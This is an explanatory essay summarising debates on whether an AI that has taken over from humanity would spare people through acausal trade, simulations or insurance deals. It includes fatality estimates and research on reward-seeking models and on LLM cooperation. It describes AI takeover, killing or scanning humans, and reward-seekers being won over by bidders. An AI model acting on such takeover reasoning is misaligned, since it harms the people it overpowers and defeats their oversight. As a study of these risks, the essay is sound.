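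A commenter called dxu sided with Soares, arguing that an ideal reasoner prefers the simplest explanation of what it sees. A program that describes an AI in base reality only has to locate the AI, while one that describes a simulated AI has to locate the simulators and then the simulation. Matolcsi answered that pointing to a server on a distant planet takes no more bits than pointing to the Earth. Soares said this would be true if the simulators could run only one simulation, but they had to choose among 2^*N*, and specifying which one took another *N* bits.

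By this point neither man thought he could persuade the other. Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that judges they both trusted would side with him, and Soares accepted on condition that they could agree on three judges and the terms. They started to work out the wording in private, and Soares changed his mind before any judge saw it.

Soares conceded that the survivors' guesses need not be more spread out than reality in any sense that matters. However uncertain the survivors are, they run their simulations in real branches of substantial weight. They might not have to guess at all, since they could watch alien life evolve in their own territory and wait until it was about to launch an unaligned AI. He also conceded that the deal could work even if the guesses were widely spread. An AI should accept as long as the simulations are convincing and it can't foresee any difference between the goals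 of simulated AIs and real ones, because AIs that accept will together control more of reality. He called his own argument that the survivors couldn't concentrate on sufficiently real AIs "straightforwardly incorrect".

Soares did not concede that the simulations were useful. He said that if the survivors can find a real AI that has just defeated its makers, they don't need to hide from it and test it, because they can show themselves and buy the makers' freedom. He called this sale to local aliens. Matolcsi still wanted to run some simulations from scratch, because an AI that eventually found no friendly aliens within reach would otherwise have less reason to spare its makers.

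Dxu then objected that Soares had conceded too much. If the survivors' guesses are widely spread, most of the histories they simulate match nothing in physical reality. An ideal reasoner might find itself in a physical world that no simulator had copied exactly, and it would correctly conclude that it was real. Dxu acknowledged that the reasoner would have to tell a very good simulation from a perfect one, which no limited mind can do. Soares agreed that it might be hard to fool a superintelligence for this reason, but thought this didn't matter as long as sale to local aliens remained possible. The objection is also weaker against Matolcsi's plan than against simulations in general, because under the plan a young AI would bind itself before it is clever enough to check whether it is in a simulation.

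### How AIs might actually respond

All this assumes that the AI cares about such arguments. Yair Halberstadt, another commenter, imagined it turning everyone into paperclips while someone ran behind it stammering about the simulation argument. Greenblatt replied that sparing people would be in the AI's own interest. Halberstadt agreed, given a series of assumptions, but said the AI could also just not do it. Matolcsi was very sympathetic to Halberstadt's point, and complained that almost everyone else in the discussion had assumed the AI would behave optimally. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* also drew the opposite complaint from the commenter Lao Mein, who thought that an AI open to such arguments would fall for every other trick of the kind and never take over.

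More recent work on AI motivations somewhat supports the worry about exploitation. Training might produce an AI that wants reward itself, or something closely tied to it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes AIs that seek reward over a whole task from AIs that care only about the return on a single action, which may be less likely to take over. In February 2026, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research asked whether reward-seekers would respond to distant incentives. In May, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggested that they might. Many of them would be so easily satisfied that other misaligned AIs, or people trying to seize power, could easily win them over, perhaps without getting inside the company that built them. Such an AI might well accept the survivors' offer, but it might first accept a worse offer from someone else.

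It is hard to tell from an AI's successes whether it wants reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recalls a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin.

Experiments have also tested whether language models cooperate for the kind of reason that acausal trade requires. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting pays better whatever the other player does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. The researchers then told the models how similar they were to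 the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as CDT recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but went back to defecting at higher levels.

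In their written reasoning, the models mentioned their own payoff far more than the common good. The survivors would hope for this, since they need a selfish AI to give something up because its choice is evidence of what someone else will do. But some models cooperated on very poor evidence. Three did so when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Kundu and colleagues found that two were swayed by scores that were random noise. Cooperation also became much harder with more than two players. The results show how these models reason in a small game without control of a planet at stake, and not what an AI would do after a takeover.

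Better reasoners may be more open to the trade. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models favoured EDT more. Emery Cooper looked at 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the EDT answer. EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of them, and ordinary EDT differs from both FDT and an updateless version of EDT on only two, so most of the model's departures from EDT don't suggest that it prefers an updateless theory. This matters because only an updateless AI would still have reason to keep the deal once it was certain that it was in base reality, as with the transparent box.

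## Whether the survivors could afford to pay

Greenblatt and Soares disagreed about how much the survivors could offer, but they used the same test of whether an offer was enough. If survivors hold 1/*X* of reality and offer 1/*Y* of what they own, the offer is worth 1/(*XY*) of a universe to an AI that cares about every branch in proportion to its weight. The AI should accept if it would give up less than that by sparing humans.

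In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt assumed, conservatively in his view, that evolved life, human or alien, ends up with 1% of reality and spends a millionth of its resources on saving strangers from their AIs. That makes the offer one part in 100 million, which is also the most that Matolcsi thought an AI with alien rivals would lose by delaying for a year. The offer just covers the loss, with nothing left over to persuade a doubtful AI. If the delay is under a month and the AI loses less than a billionth, as Greenblatt guessed a year later, the same offer is more than ten times the loss.

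Survivors in only one branch in a billion can't compensate the AI for a year's delay, because even their whole universe is worth only a tenth of what the AI would lose. They could still compensate it for keeping people as digital copies, if that used only a trillionth of the AI's resources, by giving up a thousandth of their own.

In an earlier post, *Logical Decision Theories*, Noosphere89 (2022) tried to avoid this arithmetic by arguing that an infinite multiverse contains infinitely many humans and infinitely many unaligned AIs, so neither side can run out of resources and they should split everything equally. The commenter interstice replied that one kind of world can still have more weight than another in an infinite multiverse, and that bargaining power would depend on that weight. This seems right, because otherwise a one-in-a-billion chance of success would be as good a bargaining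 position as a near certainty.

### How rare the survivors might be

Soares thought that humanity might survive in far fewer than one in a billion branches. He had warned in 2022 that people can't infer the share of branches in which humanity survives from their own uncertainty. Someone who gives humanity a 50% chance may not know whether people can muddle their way to an aligned AI or whether the problem is far beyond them, and the share of branches that succeed would not be half in either case. An AI that has just taken over has watched humanity fail, which is some evidence that the problem was beyond them.

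Matolcsi was puzzled by the 2^-75 that Soares had used in 2022, and at first took it for the chance of success in the last minute before someone switches the AI on. Soares explained that it is the branch weight below which a whole universe is no longer enough to trade for one star, and that he hadn't meant it as an estimate of anyone's chances.

A year's delay is worth far more than a star, so the survivors would run out of resources much sooner. Only 27 coincidences, each with even odds, would bring their weight below one in 100 million. A one-in-a-billion chance of success would be enough for Matolcsi's argument to fail, though he had written that the chance would have to be astronomically low.

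Soares's guess at the real odds was that, if Earth is doomed, more than 75 quantum events would probably have to go differently from 2024 onwards to save it, though he hadn't thought about it in detail. If the changes could start 50 years earlier, he thought 75 would very likely be enough, because small disturbances change which children people have, and a different population might cope better. Once people can hear the AI's self-replicating factories coming towards them, 75 would very likely be too few.

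The survivors' willingness to pay also depends on when their branch split from ours. Survivors from a recent split are nearly the same people as the dead and have every reason to care about them, but there are hardly any such survivors. There may be many more if the split happened generations ago, but they would have vastly more failed worlds to choose from and less reason to choose ours. Soares added that people can be very particular about who counts as themselves. He had watched a friend lose a quantum coin toss for a treat and mourn that a different person would get to eat it.

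Matolcsi saw no reason to start from the present rather than 200 years ago, as long as the other civilization was similar enough to ours to think of the same scheme. He also argued that our willingness to pay is evidence of theirs, so in a sense our own decision helps save us. Soares compared this to a child who watches a fireman pull a woman from a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. Matolcsi thought the comparison fair for distant civilizations, but not for survivors who are genetic copies of people alive today.

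He and Greenblatt also thought that such fixed odds were inconsistent with Soares's choice of career. If quantum chance can shift the outcome by no more than one part in 2^75, and quantum chance helped to determine that Soares was born, then his life's work can't shift it by more than that either, and he would do more good by buying bednets against malaria. Matolcsi also found the odds implausible because so much could happen in five years. For example, someone might drop a nuclear weapon on Taiwan and halt chip production, or El Salvador might legalize experiments on designer babies.

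Greenblatt quantified the objection by supposing that the risk of an AI takeover would be one in 10 billion higher without Soares. About 35 years ago, roughly one bit of quantum randomness decided whether someone like Soares would exist, so a single bit can change the risk by that much. Going back only ten years, a few bits might spare him an illness and give him one more week of work, which would lower the risk by about one in 10 trillion. Both figures are far larger than 2^-75. But Greenblatt admitted that survival in one branch in 10 billion would be "rough from a trade perspective", and it fails the test for a year's delay.

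Soares answered that people can sensibly work to save a world even if physics has already settled its fate, as long as they don't know what that fate is. He worked for the worlds where his choices matter, and his pessimism about branches applied only to doomed worlds. This answers the charge of inconsistency, because Greenblatt's calculation averages over both kinds of world, as Greenblatt partly acknowledged. It also means that people in a doomed world would have few survivors of their own kind to rely on and would need help from civilizations whose success didn't depend on the same facts as theirs.

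### An insurance pool

Greenblatt proposed that such civilizations could insure one another. He imagined three inhabited planets of equal weight in the same universe. The aliens on each planet think they have a 50% chance of losing it to an AI, the three risks are independent, and all the aliens know this. They badly want to live and would pay up to a thousandth of their future resources to do so. They agree that any aliens who keep their planet will pay the AIs on the others to spare their makers. Aliens who would not have paid get no help if they lose their planet.

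Without the pool, each planet's people survive with probability 1/2. In the pool, they die only if all three planets fail, which has probability 1/8, so their chance of survival rises to 7/8. A successful planet would have enough resources to compensate the AIs on the failed ones. If an AI loses one part in 100 million of its resources by delaying a year, one successful planet that gives up a thousandth of its resources could make up this loss for the AIs on 100,000 failed planets of the same size.

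The gain disappears if the failures are perfectly correlated. Either all three planets succeed and none needs help, or all three fail and nobody is left to provide it, so the chance of survival stays at 1/2. Soares thought near-perfect correlation was a good guess. Alignment might be a problem that a much wiser civilization could solve but that Earth and every planet like it are nowhere near solving. Members of a pool could lower the correlation somewhat by choosing their safety strategies at random, so that they didn't all make the same mistake, but this wouldn't help if every strategy within their reach fails.

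Greenblatt thought that even strongly correlated failures would leave enough survivors. He understood Soares to put the risk of takeover at about 85%, and imagined a pool of all the civilizations that look about as competent as ours. He expected more than one in a thousand of those civilizations to keep control of their AIs, even in the worst tenth of the possibilities. By the test, survivors with a thousandth of reality would have to give one part in 100,000 of their resources to cover a year's delay. That is ten times the share Greenblatt first suggested, but only a hundredth of what his imaginary aliens were willing to give.

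Soares also doubted that competent civilizations would join. He granted that the aliens would want the deal if they had no other options, but he argued that the competent ones could work out that they were competent by thinking a little longer. People don't join a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large throat tumour. Someone may still give him money out of kindness, but as charity rather than insurance.

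Greenblatt replied that the smoker would have wanted to join at the age of ten, before he started smoking, and so would everyone else. Similarly, if each planet could find out by thinking whether its risk was 99.99999% or 0.0000001%, all of them would prefer to make the deal before doing so. He compared this to counterfactual mugging, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you a large prize, but only if it expected you to hand over a small sum on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the money. An agent that follows UDT pays, because paying is part of the policy that does best overall. Greenblatt argued that a competent civilization is in the same position when a failed one needs its help, even if it could have worked out its risk in advance.

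Soares accepted that agents sometimes do well to ignore what they know, but thought the difficulty depends on what they have to ignore. Ignoring a digit of pi is easy. Ignoring your own competence means giving up knowledge tied to your ability to think at all, and he compared the pool to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print. A competent civilization could find better insurance elsewhere. For example, it might have a few rogues who could have launched an AI too early, and it would know much more about what that AI wanted than about the AIs of distant strangers. Greenblatt said he wasn't trying to trick anyone more competent than us. Our own civilization might be one of those that contribute, and since keeping people alive takes so few resources, he expected that people who really cared about it could find a workable arrangement.

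James Faville, another commenter, questioned who would be making the deal. Present-day humans can't predict aliens or rescue them, so the aligned AI that humanity builds if it succeeds would have to make the deal. That AI never exists in a failed world, and Soares had assumed that others would refuse to deal with it for that reason. Faville thought that agents who want more resources would often deal with parties that might not exist, but would value their promises less. A partner who bargains before working out whether humanity succeeds would discount humanity's promise by something like Soares's 85% risk of failure, and the tiny weight of surviving branches would not matter.

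He also answered the point about competence. Whether a civilization succeeds depends partly on its physical history and partly on logical facts about which histories lead to aligned AI. A trading partner could consider the whole history and ignore only the logical facts when it decides. For a mature AI, those facts concern the people who built it and have little to do with how well it thinks, so ignoring them is more like ignoring a digit of pi.

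Faville guessed that humanity has a 30% chance of substantially surviving a misaligned AI through some kind of insurance trade, if it doesn't survive in a way that takes fewer resources. He gave another 15% to cooperation between distant agents who treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents do, and 10% to related schemes. He listed several ways the insurance could fail: partners might have better trades available, finding each other might take too many resources, or humanity's AI might attach so many conditions to the resources it handed over that they were worth little. His argument is the best reply to the smoker comparison in the discussion, but it requires AIs willing to ignore facts they could easily work out, and he wasn't sure how many of Earth's possible AIs would do this.

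### Other buyers

An AI that can trade across reality will receive other offers. Soares imagined an AI in another doomed branch that would turn its last two planets into paperclips if the AI here turned the Earth into staples. If that AI's branch had more weight than the human survivors' branches, its offer would be better. Matolcsi thought few others would make offers for the Earth in particular. An AI that values every planet equally has no reason to give up two planets for one, whereas some humans would give up a galaxy to save their families. Greenblatt accepted that some aliens might give up a huge share of their resources to perform rituals on a captured civilization, but he doubted it.

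Soares expected most of the bidding to come from local aliens. An unaligned AI could scan the people it kills, store their minds, and sell them to aliens it meets as it expands. Some buyers might give people a pleasant life, but others would want human minds for reasons of their own.

Soares thought contracts would explain only some of these purchases. People who say they would rescue aliens from an unaligned AI don't usually make this conditional on whether the aliens would have done the same for them. They would act out of kindness, and alien buyers may act on whims that humans wouldn't recognize. Soares conceded that the share of aliens acting under some agreement was "not vanishingly small", but he advised people to expect oblivion after an AI takeover, or failing that "some weird shit".

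Distant insurers might not pay the AI at all. Soares pointed out that they could simulate the dead civilization themselves instead of bargaining with the AI. He also suspected that an AI that heard about humanity's insurance might toss quantum coins and spare people in only a tiny fraction of branches. To the people in the other branches, this would feel about as relevant as the chance of waking up in someone's simulation after a car crash. At the end of their exchange, Greenblatt guessed that insurance had a 35% chance of mattering on his own view of the risks and 20% on Soares's, assuming that kindness hadn't already achieved most of what insurance could.

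In 2025, a commenter on Redwood Research's notes argued more directly for storage. A young AI won't know who the buyers are, and stored minds can be sold to almost any of them, including curious zookeepers who would like a pristine copy. Living people on an intact Earth appeal mainly to altruists who want that. The AI can also rebuild a solar system later if someone asks for one. Greenblatt replied that keeping people physically alive costs little more than scanning them, and that buyers who care about humans would probably care about what humans want. He would also be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered as bad as death. But the AI has to choose before hearing from any bidder, which favours storage unless it can already predict that living people will bring a better price.

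### What this means for the death toll

Matolcsi ended his post by asking people to stop claiming that AI has a more than 80% chance of killing literally everyone, or to explain where his argument against that claim went wrong. He considered the argument strong, but added that a takeover might still kill billions, and that losing the rest of the universe would be a huge tragedy even if the Earth survived.

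Habryka replied that trade only multiplies whatever success people have with alignment. Survivors can exchange some of their resources for influence in worlds where humanity lost, but they have to win those resources first, and game theory can't increase humanity's overall share of reality. Anyone who expects alignment to fail should therefore expect trade to fail too. He also thought the argument shouldn't change what people do now. They should still try to keep as much control over the future as they can, and decide later how to use it.

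This is right about control of the universe, but deaths in failed worlds don't follow the same rule, because the price of sparing people is roughly fixed. Survivors with 10% of reality can easily pay it, and survivors with 20% might save no more lives. If the survivors can't afford the price, a somewhat larger share may still save nobody. So trade could greatly reduce expected deaths without increasing humanity's expected share of the universe.

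Habryka's deeper complaint was that "killing billions" understated an event that ends humanity's control of its future, since a few billion deaths amount to a few decades of population growth. Greenblatt offered to say that a takeover would end human control and would probably kill billions. He would not say that everyone would die, because he thought that might well be less than 50% likely.

He gave fuller estimates a year later in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He guessed that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people then alive will die on average, and there is about a 25% chance of literal extinction. He attributed 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to AIs that let their industrial expansion destroy the conditions people need to live, another 4 to AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and about 5 to the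 takeover itself. If humanity avoids extinction, he expected about 35% of people to die. He counted people scanned without their consent as dead unless they would be content with the result on reflection, so minds in storage would mostly count as dead.

These figures depend on his guess that AIs have an 85% chance of being at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, either because they care a little or because someone offers them something in return. One reader of the notes thought this far too high, and gave 1% to AIs that care about humans for their own sake, 1% to trade with human survivors in other branches, and 5–10% to trade with aliens, now or in the future.

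Another reader objected that a billionth of the reachable universe still contains whole galaxies. Someone who slightly likes apples but much prefers peaches spends the whole fruit budget on peaches. Similarly, an AI that slightly likes humans might always choose the extra galaxies over sparing them. This is a strong objection to relying on an AI's slight kindness, but a weaker one to trade, because the survivors would give the AI paperclips or whatever else it wants most. But they would have to care enough about strangers to give up galaxies of their own.

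Greenblatt became a little less optimistic during that discussion. He put a 35% chance on AIs caring enough to spend more than one part in 10 billion of their resources on keeping people alive. He put a 75% chance on trade making this worthwhile for them, provided that they care about acausal trade and nobody offers them more for something else. He left the risk of something close to extinction at about 25%, but raised to 35% the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity or do something as bad to them.
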